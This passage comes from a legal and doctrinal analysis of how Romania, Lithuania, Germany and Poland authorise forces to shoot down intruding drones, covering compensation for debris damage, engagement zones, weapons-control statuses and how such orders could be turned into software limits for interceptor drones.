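In such a zone, the hypothetical drone would be a lawful target whatever it carried. Outside it, the minister or a person he authorises can still order force against an aircraft that someone is using as a weapon. A June 2026 government draft, Lietuvos Respublikos Vyriausybė's *Lietuvos Respublikos karinės jėgos naudojimo statuto 1, 2, 8, 10 straipsnių pakeitimo* (2026), appears to tighten this test. It requires factual data showing that the aircraft is a weapon, whereas the earlier text covered an aircraft that was "possibly" one. A crew with six and a half minutes would struggle to obtain such data, so whether the drone could lawfully be shot down would depend largely on where the chief of defence has drawn his zones. Soldiers on duty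 may also use their individual weapons against drones that break flight rules or threaten the defence forces' work, but it is unclear whether this power extends to using an interceptor drone.

Under German law, the armed forces' power to shoot down a drone depends on whose drone it is. In its *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025), a bill to amend the Aviation Security Act, the federal government (Bundesregierung) says that stopping a foreign state's military drone in German airspace counts as national defence, and that the armed forces already have the power to shoot it down. Other drones are mainly a matter for the police, whom the armed forces can only assist. Until 2026, the armed forces could not use weapons or jammers against drones when assisting the police.

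Germany amended its Aviation Security Act in 2026. The Bundestag passed the bill unchanged on 26 February (*Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes*, 2026), and the Bundesrat, which represents the states, cleared it on 6 March (Stemmler, *Ernte nach der Drohnenpanik*, 2026). The new section 15a lets the armed forces use weapons or other means against a drone to prevent a "particularly grave accident", which the Constitutional Court takes to mean an event of catastrophic proportions. The government's examples include an attack on a large crowd or a liquefied gas terminal. A drone that only photographs a power station would probably not meet this standard.

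Someone has to judge where a drone came from before deciding which rules govern the shot, but the crew may not know whether a foreign army launched it or a saboteur did so from a van. If radar has followed the drone from beyond the border, a defence case is the more natural reading. If it first appears over a German port, the crew has much less evidence of its origin. Section 15a requires the federal police to alert the armed forces at once if there are concrete signs of a defence case, and the armed forces then decide whether they can treat it as one.

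Poland regulates unauthorised flights across its border partly through its 1990 Act on the Protection of the State Border. As officials describe it, Polish practice is closest to the Romanian rule. For instance, the order of 17 September 2026 made crossing the border the condition for opening fire.

### Why it matters that nobody is on board

Romania's law treats crewed aircraft much more cautiously than drones. Forces must normally try to contact a crewed aircraft, give it instructions, intercept it and fire a warning before they may destroy it. These steps are not required when a foreign military aircraft attacks or manoeuvres to attack. If a crew is lost or has a technical fault, forces may do no more than intercept the aircraft, and their task is to help it continue or land safely. The law does not extend this protection to a drone that strays across the border for the same reasons.

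Germany's Federal Constitutional Court explained the main reason for this difference on 15 February 2006. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany had passed an Aviation Security Act that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked airliner if the circumstances suggested that someone meant to use it against human lives and shooting it down was the only way to avert the danger. The Court struck this provision down. It held that by killing innocent passengers to save people on the ground, the state would treat the passengers as mere objects, violating their right to life and their human dignity.

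Supporters of the provision argued that the passengers would die anyway. The Court replied that human life is equally protected however little of it remains. It also doubted that officials on the ground could be certain what was happening on board. Both points apply to any aircraft carrying innocent people, no matter how good the radar or the chain of command is. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down a similar power to shoot down civil aircraft in September 2008.

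The German Court accepted that this argument did not apply to an aircraft carrying nobody, or only the attackers. It still struck down the whole provision because it held that the constitution did not let the armed forces use military weapons in disaster relief. In 2012 the Court relaxed that position for catastrophes, which made the 2026 amendment possible. The government's explanation of section 15a repeats the two conditions from the old airliner provision almost word for word, but applies them to drones and covers attacks on critical facilities as well as on human life.

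Shooting down an airliner would certainly kill its passengers. A drone carries none, but shooting it down still puts people on the ground at risk, and they have a right to life. The crew can often reduce that risk by choosing where to fire. On 24 July 2026 a Romanian F-16 pilot shot down a drone near Padina, over what the president called an uninhabited area, and the fragments fell on a wheat field, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Romania shoots down drone in airspace incursion for first time*. The same shot over a town would be harder to justify under a law that gives priority to protecting life.

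The looser rules for drones also depend on no one being aboard. If a crew mistakes a light aircraft for a drone, it will apply the wrong part of the law and skip the steps that might have revealed the mistake. A country that makes drones easier to shoot down therefore has more reason to require positive identification.

### The four countries compared

| Question | Romania | Lithuania | Germany | Poland (officials' accounts) |
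|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which drones may forces destroy? | Any that cross the border illegally and fly without authorisation | Those that break the rules of a prohibited or restricted zone, or serve as weapons | Foreign military drones; others only to prevent a catastrophe | Drones that cross the border, once identified |
| Who decides? | Commanders whom the heads of defence and security institutions designate | Defence minister or a person he authorises | Armed forces in a defence case; otherwise the defence ministry, at a state's request | Operational commander, who can authorise pilots and missile crews |
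| What must come first? | Assessment of the threat; destruction is the last resort | Assessment of necessity and proportionality | In disaster relief, a search for less harmful measures | Identification; since 1 October 2026, sensor data can be enough |
| May the army act away from its bases? | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the cases above | Yes |
| Does the law cover allied forces? | Yes, under treaties and technical arrangements | Yes, by implication | NATO air defence continues as before; section 15a covers only German forces | Allied fighters operate there under Uedem |
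| Who pays for damage on the ground? | No specific rule | The state, for direct losses | No new rule | Not specified |
| Does it regulate autonomous weapons? | No | No; it mentions autonomy only in targets | No | Not specified |

The Lithuanian amendments use the word "autonomously" to describe what forces may shoot at. Parliament extended the power to use force against drones to cover "other autonomously or remotely controlled objects" moving through the air. None of the Lithuanian, Romanian or German provisions regulates weapons that pick their own targets. The Romanian and German provisions are broad enough to include an interceptor drone, since Romania's law refers to "adequate means" and Germany's to weapons or other means of acting on a drone.

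An interceptor drone in human-authorised mode fits these laws fairly easily, because a person with the right authority approves an attack on a particular track. Human-supervised mode is harder to fit with the Romanian text, which allows destruction only after someone has considered all the specific circumstances of the event. A commander who switches on a weapon for the night approves its use before any drone has appeared, so he cannot have considered those circumstances.

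A Polish pilot must identify the target before firing, so a person examines each case even though Poland's commander also gives permission before knowing which drone will come. If the weapon alone makes that check, it is doubtful that anyone has met the Romanian condition. Lithuania could settle this more easily, because its law leaves the detailed conditions to rules of engagement that the minister or chief of defence approves. Those rules could require a person to approve each target without a change to the statute.

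### Who pays when debris falls

Lithuania has gone furthest on compensation, after finding a gap in its law. Its civil code required the state to pay for damage its forces caused unlawfully, but it covered damage from lawful force only if another statute provided for it, and none did. The government's explanatory memorandum, *Aiškinamasis raštas dėl Lietuvos Respublikos karinės jėgos naudojimo statuto*, cites a house in Poland damaged in September 2025 when forces acted against a Russian drone. A Lithuanian in the same position could in theory have claimed against whoever sent the drone, but would have had little chance of collecting the money.

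Parliament closed the gap at the end of June 2026, and the cabinet later approved the procedure. Diena.lt's *Nuostoliai dėl karių numuštų dronų* reports that people, companies and other organisations can apply to the defence ministry for compensation, and the ministry normally has 20 working days to decide. The state covers direct losses but not lost income or distress. Under the draft law, applicants have three years to claim, and the state can spread large payments over ten years. The owners of a damaged factory might therefore recover their repair costs slowly and get nothing for income lost while it was closed.

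The scheme also covers damage by allied forces. The NATO Status of Forces Agreement makes the sending country responsible for 75 per cent of the damage its troops cause on duty, but Lithuania has waived its claim to that share when the troops used force lawfully. Its defence minister, Robertas Kaunas, argued that soldiers should not have to think about bureaucracy while removing a threat. This is reasonable, because crews should not let an armed drone continue towards a town for fear of the cost of damage. But compensation must not make them less careful about where the debris will land.

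### When one force has the power and another has the weapon

Germany's division of powers between army and police shows how a gap in the law can prevent forces from shooting down a drone. Before the amendment, the armed forces could help a state's police by forcing an aircraft off course, making it land, threatening to use weapons or firing warning shots, but they could not fire at the drone itself. The permitted measures were the ones least likely to work against an aircraft with nobody on board. The army could also lend detection equipment, so it might track a drone to its target without being allowed to shoot it down.

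The police, by contrast, may have the legal power to stop a drone but lack the equipment. In April 2026, Brandenburg gave its state police the power to use suitable technical means against a dangerous drone, its control unit or its control link if other methods would be hopeless or much harder (Landtag Brandenburg, 2026). But if the officers near the town have only a jammer that cuts the link between a drone and its operator, they may be unable to stop a drone that follows a programmed route.

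They can ask the armed forces for help, but this takes time. The amendment moved the decision from the defence minister, who had to consult the interior minister, to the defence ministry, which can delegate it, for example to the head of the air force. This is useful, but the ministry can act only when the affected state asks. The armed forces also do not normally keep units ready for this, except sometimes at large events such as summits. Unless a unit is already nearby, the drone in this example would reach the town before help did.

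The quicker procedure also covers only a disaster within one state. The Constitutional Court held in 2013 that if a disaster affects more than one state, the federal government must decide collectively, even in an emergency. A drone that threatened targets on both sides of a state boundary could therefore require a cabinet decision when there is no time for one. Treating the drone as a foreign military aircraft would avoid the need for that decision, which creates an incentive to classify a case as defence before the evidence supports it.

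German lawyers disagree about how far the constitution is responsible for this. Verfassungsblog's *Kein Hindernis für die Drohnenabwehr* (2026) considers reconnaissance drones, which are hard to present as an impending catastrophe. It argues that the armed forces should protect military sites against them and state police should protect civilian ones. This division gives every site a defender and is easy to map. It works only if the states buy equipment that can stop the drones they are likely to face, and if a drone's course makes its target clear.

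Romanian law instead gives the same powers to the army, police and other security institutions, coordinated by the defence ministry. Owners of sites that need protection must also install and maintain counter-drone measures and make the equipment available to the forces authorised to use it. In Germany, members of parliament have called for operators of critical infrastructure to receive powers of their own, according to Table.Media's *German Bundestag wants to involve critical infrastructure operators more closely* (2026). The Romanian arrangement seems safer for weapons that explode or fall, because it puts the equipment where it is needed but leaves the decision to use it to a public force.

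A crew also needs a launch site. The Romanian law lets forces destroy a drone but does not let them enter private land to do so. The only clear site near the town may be a farmer's field, and other rules may require his consent. If he refuses or cannot be reached, the crew cannot set up there, even with a lawful target and a suitable weapon. The authorities should agree access in advance for the sites they expect to use.

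Lithuania had a legal gap because two of its laws did not match. In November 2024 it amended its Aviation Law to let forces act against other remotely or autonomously controlled objects as well as drones, under the conditions set in the laws that govern the military. But the statute on military force still covered only drones, so for more than a year and a half forces could not use the new power.

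Better laws do not guarantee that forces will shoot drones down. Romania first shot one down more than a year after it enacted its law.

### What an allied crew has to check

*NATO considers unified rules for downing aircraft that violates Europe airspace* (Euromaidan Press, October 2025) relayed a report that the alliance was discussing common criteria for shooting down intruding military aircraft, based on the aircraft's weapons and flight path. Such criteria would help crews judge threats consistently, but national law would still determine whether a shot is lawful.

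Suppose a German crew with interceptor drones deploys to Lithuania, and the hypothetical drone crosses the border. The crew must first know whether the drone is inside a zone that the chief of defence has closed or restricted. If it is, breaking the zone's rules may be enough. Otherwise, someone needs evidence that the drone is a weapon. The crew must also know whether the minister, or a person he has authorised, has decided to allow force. It cannot rely on Section 15a, because that power is for assisting German states.

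The crew then has to check its own country's limits. Germany may have imposed a national caveat narrower than Lithuanian law, such as allowing fire only at drones that appear to be armed. In that case the crew cannot fire at an apparent decoy, even if a Lithuanian crew beside it could. If German orders were broader than Lithuanian law, the crew would still have to respect the Lithuanian limit. Because the crew can fire only when both sets of rules allow it, its commander should combine them into one short list before the deployment.

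If the crew moves to Romania, the drone's illegal border crossing brings it within the law wherever it is. Allied forces may act under treaties and technical arrangements as long as they respect Romanian law, but the crew still needs an order or approval from someone authorised to give it. For crewed aircraft, Romanian law lets people authorised under NATO's plans order an interception, but reserves decisions on warning shots and destruction for people named by the Supreme Council of National Defence. For drones, it names Romanian commanders but does not specify how their authority relates to NATO's. The technical arrangements would have to settle this, and the crew should know the answer before its first watch.

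Permission to destroy a drone over Lithuania does not extend to Latvia, even though the two countries are allies. The interceptor in the earlier example flew about 11.5 km before meeting the drone, far enough to enter a neighbouring country if the crew was near the border. Unless the two governments have agreed otherwise, the crew would have to call the interceptor off before it crossed, and should not launch if the commit point would come too early for that.

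## Engagement zones and weapons-control orders set in advance

Before it launches, an interceptor crew must know other limits besides the border. Planners divide a country's own airspace into engagement zones, each assigned to a given kind of weapon. A commander then sets a weapons control status (free, tight or hold), which determines how sure a crew must be before it fires. Civil aviation authorities can also close the same airspace to ordinary traffic to reduce the risk that a crew mistakes an innocent aircraft for a drone.

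### Dividing the airspace between weapons

NATO's doctrine for airspace control, *AJP-3.3.5*, defines a weapon engagement zone as airspace "normally reserved for engagements by a specific weapon system". The 2017 edition of *JP 3-01*, the US military's doctrine for countering air and missile threats, defines the term very similarly and explains in more detail how planners use the zones. The US military issued a new edition in April 2023, according to the US Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*, so some details may have changed. Both publications explain a method, but the zones NATO has in force over Poland or the Baltic states are not public.

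Air threats are normally the responsibility of fighters in a fighter engagement zone and of surface-to-air missiles in a missile engagement zone. US doctrine also has a short-range air defence engagement zone, which can sit inside a larger missile zone and suits weapons that protect a single site or town. In a joint engagement zone, fighters and missiles operate in the same airspace at the same time.

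US planners generally draw the missile zones first, making them large enough for missiles to hit a threat early. They then add fighter zones, which normally extend upwards from the altitude that separates aeroplanes from helicopters. If a missile zone and a fighter zone cover the same ground, planners can stack one above the other. A pilot then knows which heights to avoid, and a missile crew knows that an aircraft in its zone is unlikely to be a friendly fighter. But a low drone can fly underneath a fighter zone, and if nobody has drawn a short-range zone below, no weapon is assigned to engage it.

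A joint zone avoids such gaps but is harder to run. Under *JP 3-01*, it is appropriate only when commanders have great confidence in their shared picture of the airspace and can keep missiles away from friendly fighters. Allies practised this kind of cooperation in November 2026, when Turkish, Belgian, Finnish and Italian fighters trained with Lithuanian NASAMS missile systems to defend the Baltic states against drones, as UNIAN reported, citing *Forbes*.

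Neither doctrine lists an engagement zone for interceptor drones. These drones take off from the ground like missiles but may fly for minutes like aircraft, so they need airspace to travel through as well as to attack in. NATO doctrine does include an area for uncrewed aircraft, and it lets the airspace control authority define other areas if the standard ones do not meet its needs. A planner could therefore place a short-range engagement zone and an uncrewed aircraft area over the same strip of land.

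### Restricted airspace along Poland's border

Poland has restricted low-level flying along its borders with Ukraine and Belarus since about 20 drones entered the country in September 2025. A 2019 regulation allows such restrictions for up to three months at a time, so Poland has to keep renewing them, according to Militarnyi's *Poland Extends Airspace Restrictions on Border with Ukraine and Belarus* (2025). One zone, EP R131, was in force from 10 June to 9 September 2026. It reached 20 to 50 km into Poland and from the ground to about 3,000 metres, according to Defence Blog's *Poland shuts low-altitude airspace on Ukraine and Belarus borders* (2026). Its replacement, EP R134, which runs until 9 December, has a similar height, according to Hromadske's *Poland imposes new flight restrictions in east* (2026).

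At night, the restrictions ban most flights, with exceptions including military aircraft. Airliners at cruising height can continue as usual, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Poland closes border airspace with Ukraine and Belarus for 3 months* (2026). Under the September 2025 rules, crewed civilian aircraft could fly in the zone by day if they had filed a flight plan, carried a suitable transponder and stayed in radio contact, according to Notes from Poland. These conditions allow scheduled flights to land at Lublin and Rzeszów, where Voyages d'Affaires' *Poland* reported no cancellations.

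The restrictions also help air defenders identify aircraft. Under what *JP 3-01* calls procedural identification, defenders assume that an aircraft is friendly while it follows the rules. They may assume that it is hostile if it breaks the rules and they cannot otherwise identify it. Assuming that an aircraft is hostile is less safe than assuming that it is friendly, because a private pilot with a broken transponder breaks the same rules as a Russian drone.

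A restricted area does not by itself give anyone permission to fire. In Poland, the operational commander still has to decide, according to an official reply to a parliamentary question, published by the Sejm. Entering a zone has more legal effect in Lithuania, where a drone that breaks the zone's rules can become a lawful target.

Poland now plans a no-fly zone along its eastern border. Deputy defence minister Cezary Tomczyk said on 25 November 2026 that the zone would let pilots shoot down incoming objects without identifying them by eye, according to The Straits Times' *Poland asks NATO to shoot down Russian missiles over Ukraine*. It is expected to take effect by the end of 2026 or in early 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *NATO rejects idea of shooting down Russian targets over Ukraine*. Polish pilots have been able to rely on sensor data since 1 October, so it is unclear what new power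 the zone would give them. Its main benefit would probably be that an unexplained track is stronger evidence of a threat when almost no other aircraft may fly there.

Closing the airspace helps only when sensors can detect what enters it. Another official reply published by the Sejm acknowledged that military radar had not detected the objects responsible for the great majority of airspace violations in the period under discussion, so changing the rules for firing would not have helped against them.

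### Free, tight and hold

Suppose a crew is watching the invented propeller drone flying at a height of 300 metres. It has no transponder signal and no flight plan, and nobody has identified it. The crew must do different things under each of the three US control statuses.

| Status | When the crew may fire under *JP 3-01* | What this means for the unidentified track |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | At "any target not positively identified as friendly" | The crew may fire unless something identifies the track as friendly |
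| Weapons tight | Only at "targets identified as hostile" | The crew must wait until the track meets the test for hostile |
| Weapons hold | Only "in self-defense or when ordered by proper higher authority" | The crew follows the track and reports it, but needs an order or a case for self-defence to fire |

*JP 3-01* describes weapons tight as the normal status. All three weapons-control statuses are subject to the rules of engagement, and none determines who has engagement authority. A crew on weapons tight may still need permission from a higher headquarters to engage each target, even after identifying it as hostile.

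How strict weapons tight is in practice depends on what the rules count as hostile. Crews will rarely be able to fire if a pilot must first see a warhead, but weapons tight is close to weapons free if every unannounced object in a closed zone counts as hostile. The public therefore learns little from a government's assurance that its crews are on weapons tight as long as the definition of hostile is secret.

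A commander can apply different statuses to different weapons and areas, and can declare a weapons free zone around an important site even if the surrounding airspace is on tight or hold. NATO doctrine reserves such zones for key assets other than airbases and advises planners to route friendly aircraft around them.

### What ordinary air traffic rules out

Weapons free is unsuitable for airspace civilians are still using. An ambulance helicopter whose transponder has failed is not positively identified as friendly, so a crew could fire at it without breaking the order. US doctrine recognises that a commander facing a mass attack may have to accept less certain identification so that nothing gets through. A single drone approaching a town in peacetime, possibly without a warhead, is a much weaker reason to risk misidentification.

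Closing the strip at night only reduces the danger, because exempt flights continue and emergencies still happen. A weapons free zone might be justifiable over a small, isolated site if every flight, including ambulances, could be kept out. It would be a poor choice for a power station beside a hospital with a helipad.

Airports create a different problem. An airliner cruising at 10 km is far above a zone that ends at 3 km, but it has to descend through that height to land at Rzeszów. Planners have to leave the approach path out of the engagement zone or stop the weapons from firing whenever an aircraft is on that path. A joint engagement zone there would be even riskier, because fighters, interceptors and airliners would all rely on the same radar picture.

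Hobby drones are slower and smaller than the hypothetical drone, but many carry no transponder, so the crew can infer little from the lack of a signal. *JP 3-01* warns that small hostile drones can be hard to tell from small friendly ones. Any hobby drones still flying during a night ban are illegal but no more dangerous than before, so the crew should not waste an interceptor on them.

### An order for the 20 km strip

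The following invented order covers the land between the border and the town for one night. It assumes that national law allows forces to destroy the drones it describes.

| Line | Order |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop attack drones from reaching the town. |
| Boundary | The strip is 30 km wide and runs from the border to the edge of town. Interceptors may hit targets only between 2 km from the border and 5 km from the town. |
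| Height | Interceptors operate from ground level to 1,000 m above the ground. Fighters stay above 1,500 m. |
| Hours | The order runs from 18:00 to 06:00 UTC tonight, then lapses. |
| Target type | Uncrewed propeller aircraft that have crossed the border, moving at 130 to 240 km/h over the ground. |
| Control status | Weapons tight. The operations centre must identify each target as hostile. If the crew loses contact with the centre, weapons hold applies. |
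| Other traffic | Civil flights need clearance from the centre. Weapons hold applies while an ambulance helicopter is in the strip. |
| Who may change it | The duty officer may restrict or cancel the order. Only the operational commander may loosen or extend it. |

The boundary leaves a band 13 km deep in which an interceptor may hit the drone, which crosses the band in about four and a quarter minutes. A crew at the edge of town with a 250 km/h interceptor must launch within about three minutes and 40 seconds of the drone crossing the border, or the interceptor will reach the drone too close to the town. If the crew launches as the drone crosses the border and the interceptor misses, a second one launched immediately can still meet the drone 6.6 km from the town.

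The speed range is wide because radar measures speed over the ground. A 50 km/h wind could give a drone with an airspeed of 185 km/h a ground speed anywhere from 135 to 235 km/h. Many light aircraft and helicopters also fly within that range, so speed is not proof that an aircraft has nobody on board.

In peacetime, a crew that has lost contact with the centre should stop firing except in self-defence, because the centre may be the only party that knows about an ambulance flight. This rule is stricter than US doctrine. *JP 3-01* uses the term "autonomous operations" for a firing unit that has lost all communication with its headquarters. The unit's commander then takes full responsibility for engaging hostile targets under the existing orders. This makes sense in a war, when the enemy may have destroyed the headquarters.

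### Turning the order into software limits

A programmer could give the interceptor and its control station the following limits.

| Line | Software limit | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | None | Whether destroying this drone serves the purpose |
| Boundary | Block the attack if the predicted meeting point is outside the band | Who is on the ground below |
| Height | Block attacks above 1,000 m over a stored terrain map | Whether the height data are right |
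| Hours | Block launches and attacks after 06:00 UTC | Whether the danger has already passed |
| Target type | Reject tracks with the wrong speed or no recorded border crossing | Whether anyone is on board |
| Control status | Require the centre's approval for one numbered track | Whether the centre identified it correctly |
| Other traffic | Block attacks while weapons hold applies | Whether an unreported aircraft is nearby |
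| Who may change it | Require the commander's credentials to loosen a limit | Whether the commander had good reason |

The boundary, height and hours are the easiest parts of the order to translate into software because they are numbers, but they still need care. The software has to predict where the interceptor will meet the drone, because checking only the interceptor's present position would let it begin an attack that ended outside the band. The interceptor also needs reliable navigation. If jamming threw off its calculated position by 2 km, it could cross the border without detecting that it had. Heights can also be mismatched when a radar reports them above sea level and the order measures them from the ground, so NATO doctrine tells planners to specify which reference they use.

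No simple limit can define "uncrewed" or "hostile". Software can compare a track's speed, shape and route with those of known drones, but the result is a judgement that may be wrong. *JP 3-01* describes existing systems, including Patriot, that can identify targets automatically. It says automatic identification saves time when there are many targets but can lead to attacks on friendly forces or civilians.

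The target filter should therefore limit what a person can approve, without replacing the approval. In human-authorised mode, someone at the centre would still have to declare a light aircraft that passed the filter hostile before the interceptor could attack it. In human-supervised mode, the interceptor could attack it unless someone intervened. A weapons-tight order would then work much more like weapons free for any aircraft that passed the filter.

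A crew's self-defence rule also does not work for autonomous software. A crew on weapons hold can judge that a drone diving at its truck is attacking it, based on what the drone appears to be doing and whether the crew has time to get away. The software could include an emergency override for the crew leader, but it should not automatically classify a drone as a danger to the crew, because any drone flying towards the town might also be flying towards the truck.

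Changing the order is also difficult because the crew can receive the change before the interceptor does. US forces generally pass on the control status by voice and tactical chat, not over the data links that connect their weapons. If the duty officer says "weapons hold" over the radio, somebody still has to enter it at the control station, and the station has to send it to any interceptor already in flight. Until then, the interceptor operates under the previous order.

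Under *JP 3-01*, "cease engagement" stops the firing sequence but lets missiles already in flight continue, while "hold fire" requires crews to stop those missiles from reaching their targets if they can. The difference matters more for an interceptor drone than for a missile because the drone spends longer in the air. The weapons-control order should state that either command makes the interceptor turn away unless it has passed its commit point.

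### Pursuit across an allied border

A chase can reach an allied border quickly. An interceptor that starts 2 km behind a drone and flies at 250 km/h, while the drone flies away at 185 km/h, needs almost two minutes to catch up and covers 7.7 km in that time. A pursuit that a crew lawfully starts in southern Lithuania might end over Poland.

NATO doctrine provides for a cross border area, a temporary segregated area over an international boundary for a specific operational need. It also calls for agreements between neighbouring commanders when they divide responsibility for airspace. These measures can keep other aircraft away from the interceptor, but the right to use the airspace does not include the right to destroy something in it. The two governments would also have to agree whose engagement authority applies once the interceptor crosses the border, how far it may go and who pays for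 damage.

NATO has a naval procedure for pursuit between engagement zones. Fighters may follow a target into a crossover zone beyond the missile zone to complete an interception, and must count down the seconds until they can engage. Neighbouring countries could adapt this by agreeing on a strip a few kilometres deep and having the pursuing crew announce its approach. But the naval procedure works within one force, whereas crews on either side of a land border might answer to different laws and commanders.

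Handing the target to the neighbour is usually simpler than pursuing it across the border. The Lithuanian crew would send its track to a Polish operations centre and turn its interceptor back, and a Polish crew would decide whether to fire. This avoids most of the legal questions, but it fails if the neighbour has no weapon in range. Allies should reserve pursuit agreements for places where such gaps are likely.

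### Poland's request to fire over Ukraine

Firing over Ukraine is a much larger step, because Ukraine is outside NATO and at war. The three missiles that hit Poland on 20 November came down about 30 to 60 km from the Ukrainian border, according to Adevărul's *Polonia le cere aliaților din NATO să doboare rachetele și dronele rusești*. On 23 November, Poland asked NATO ambassadors to explore shooting down Russian missiles heading for allied territory while they were still over Ukraine. People familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that some countries supported the idea, but the discussion was preliminary and reached no decision.

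Reports of a refusal rest mainly on what Tomczyk said two days later. UNN's *NATO did not support Poland’s proposal to shoot down Russian missiles* (2026) quotes him as saying that NATO "does not support this in any way" and that it would create "numerous complications". Earlier talks had concluded that the procedure was impossible. He did not confirm that Poland had made a new formal request. The same day, his minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, said that the discussion was continuing and that allies were more willing to have it. On 1 December, Rutte said there was "no consensus", according to Anews' *NATO chief says no consensus on shooting down Russian drones, missiles* (2026). Foreign ministers failed to reach agreement the next day. The allies seem not to have given the proposal the unanimous support it needed, which is less final than voting against it.

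Supporters want to act before a missile reaches people in NATO countries. Sikorski argued that this would be self-defence because a missile approaching Polish airspace is already a direct threat. According to the Associated Press, he told reporters that the idea came from Ukraine and that allies should study whether it was practical. His Estonian counterpart, Margus Tsahkna, argued that Russia would keep pushing if allies set no limits. US secretary of state Marco Rubio saw no reason for controversy if Poland coordinated with Ukraine, but HotNews.ro's *„Fără consens”. Rutte recunoaște eșecul țărilor NATO* reported that Washington's official position remained unclear.

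Opponents fear that the allies would become parties to the war. Rutte has so far urged allies to avoid steps that could bring more direct confrontation with Russia, according to UNN's *Rutte* (2026). German foreign minister Johann Wadephul said that NATO's task was to defend every centimetre of its own territory, no more and no less. Allies made a similar argument in 2022 when they rejected Ukraine's request for a no-fly zone. Ben Wallace, then Britain's defence secretary, warned that clashes between Western and Russian fighters could cause "a war across Europe" (NZ Herald's *Poland calls for Nato-backed no-fly zone over Ukraine*).

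The 2022 objection applies only partly to the new proposal. Hitting a missile from a launcher in Poland would not put a NATO pilot in combat with a Russian one, and Ukraine's consent would resolve any objection about its sovereignty. But Russia might still treat the interception as joining the war, and the allies would then share the consequences even if Poland acted alone. When a journalist asked Rutte whether Poland would first have to consult NATO, he avoided the question.

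There are also practical obstacles. The allies would probably need warnings from Kyiv and access to Ukrainian airspace, and Kosiniak-Kamysz doubted that any country could do this alone. Identifying targets would be at least as hard as it was for the Gripen pilot over Poland on 20 November, and pilots over Ukraine would also have to avoid Ukrainian aircraft.

Interceptor drones would add little at this range. To hit the hypothetical drone 10 km inside Ukraine, the crew at the edge of town would have to launch an interceptor while the drone was still about 32 km from the border. The interceptor would then fly 30 km, much of it over Poland, towards a drone that might turn away before reaching Poland. Better sensors would help more, whatever the allies decide about Ukraine. SACEUR has already sent a radar aircraft to watch eastern Poland, and it could give crews more warning without moving the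 engagement zone across the border.

### How zones fail

Zones protect civil and friendly aircraft only if pilots and weapon crews know where everyone is. According to NATO doctrine, unannounced transit through controlled airspace can result in friendly fire. The near miss with the Ukrainian MiG-29 in July had a similar cause. Under the sample order, an air ambulance pilot might take off before the operations centre has answered. The dispatcher therefore needs a direct line to the centre, and the duty officer should order weapons hold as soon as he hears of the flight, without waiting to see it on radar.

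Assigning two weapons to the same volume of airspace can cause a collision or let a drone through. If an F-16 descends below 1,500 metres to look at the drone just as the crew launches a small interceptor, the pilot may not see the interceptor, and its sensors may detect both the F-16 and the drone. If the pilot and crew both hold back to avoid a collision, the drone flies on. The order needs one person who can assign the target to either the pilot or the crew and make sure the other acknowledges the assignment. *JP 3-01* identifies boundaries between units as areas of risk and tells forces to rehearse coordination there, since a written plan is not enough.

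An order can also remain in force after the reason for it has gone. NATO's airspace measures include a time slot, after which a restriction ends automatically, and the sample order also lapses at a set time, 06:00. Poland's restrictions expire too, but the authorities have imposed five in a row, covering 15 months. Each renewal is a chance to check whether the zone is still necessary and correctly drawn, but it also creates a risk for interceptor crews. When EP R134 replaced EP R131 in September, a control station still using the old file would have had the wrong zone, and nothing on the crew's screen would have shown the error. The station should block launches when its file has expired, even if the crew misses an interception as a result.

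## When a monitored track becomes a target

The normal order, weapons tight, allows a crew to fire only at a target that someone has identified as hostile. In the invented example, the operations centre makes that judgement. A crew at the edge of town must launch within three minutes and 40 seconds of the drone crossing the border, so the centre has to notice the track, identify it and tell the crew before then. If radar picks up the drone 10 km before the border, the centre gains another three and a quarter minutes.

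### Seven labels for a track

NATO and US forces label each track with one of seven standard identities. Everyone connected to the same air picture sees the same label, so a fighter pilot and a ground crew should be working from the same identification.

| Identity | Meaning | When the invented drone might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Nobody has evaluated the track yet | Radar has just detected it |
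| Unknown | Someone has evaluated it, but the evidence does not settle what it is | It has no transponder signal or flight plan |
| Assumed friend | Its behaviour, characteristics or origin suggest that it is friendly | It follows a route set aside for allied drones |
| Friend | It belongs to a friendly force | An allied unit confirms that it launched the drone |
| Neutral | It neither supports nor opposes friendly forces | It turns out to be a survey plane with a broken transponder |
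| Suspect | Its behaviour, characteristics or origin suggest that it may be hostile | It enters a closed strip at night from the direction of a Russian raid |
| Hostile | It belongs to an opponent or poses a threat, by the criteria in force | The evidence meets those criteria |

Some evidence moves a track much further up or down this list than other evidence. A correct coded reply to a military interrogation signal is strong evidence of a friend, but a missing reply is weak evidence of an enemy, because civil aircraft do not carry the military equipment and military sets break down. Speed and height narrow the possibilities, but a track at 185 km/h and 300 metres could still be a drone, a light aircraft or a helicopter.

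Operators can learn much more from a track's history. If sensors have followed an object from a Russian launch site, it is not a Polish civilian in a light aircraft. Poland gets some of this history from Virazh, a Ukrainian system that combines data from sensors across Ukraine, including smartphones with microphones mounted on poles. According to Rzeczpospolita, until the near miss of 30 July 2026 the feed to Poland covered Russian missiles and drones but not Ukrainian aircraft, whose movements Kyiv guards closely because Russia wants to destroy them on the ground. The data could therefore help to identify a track as Russian, but not as Ukrainian. That night, both the Polish F-16 and some of Poland's ground-based air defences were tracking the Ukrainian MiG-29. Ukraine now tells Poland about Ukrainian aircraft near the border.

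A label is reliable only while the track it is attached to follows the same object. If radar loses the hypothetical drone behind a ridge for 40 seconds, the drone travels about 2 km before radar can pick it up again, and the next object to appear may be something else. The centre should then treat the new contact as unknown until it has evidence that it is the same object, even though this uses up time.

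### Why "hostile" is not yet permission

A hostile label records the centre's assessment of a track. Permission to fire also depends on who holds engagement authority, what national law allows and what is on the ground below. When three Russian MiG-31s entered Estonian airspace in September 2025, nobody doubted whose they were. *NATO secretary general outlines position on intercepting Russian warplanes breaching airspace* (Vysotska and Romanenko, 2025) quotes Mark Rutte as saying that NATO forces escorted the jets because they saw no immediate threat.

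A government at war can declare an opponent's forces hostile, and its own forces may then attack them simply because they belong to the opponent. In peacetime, a crew can attack an object only because of what it is doing or the danger it poses, unless national law makes its presence a sufficient reason.

### Hostile act and hostile intent

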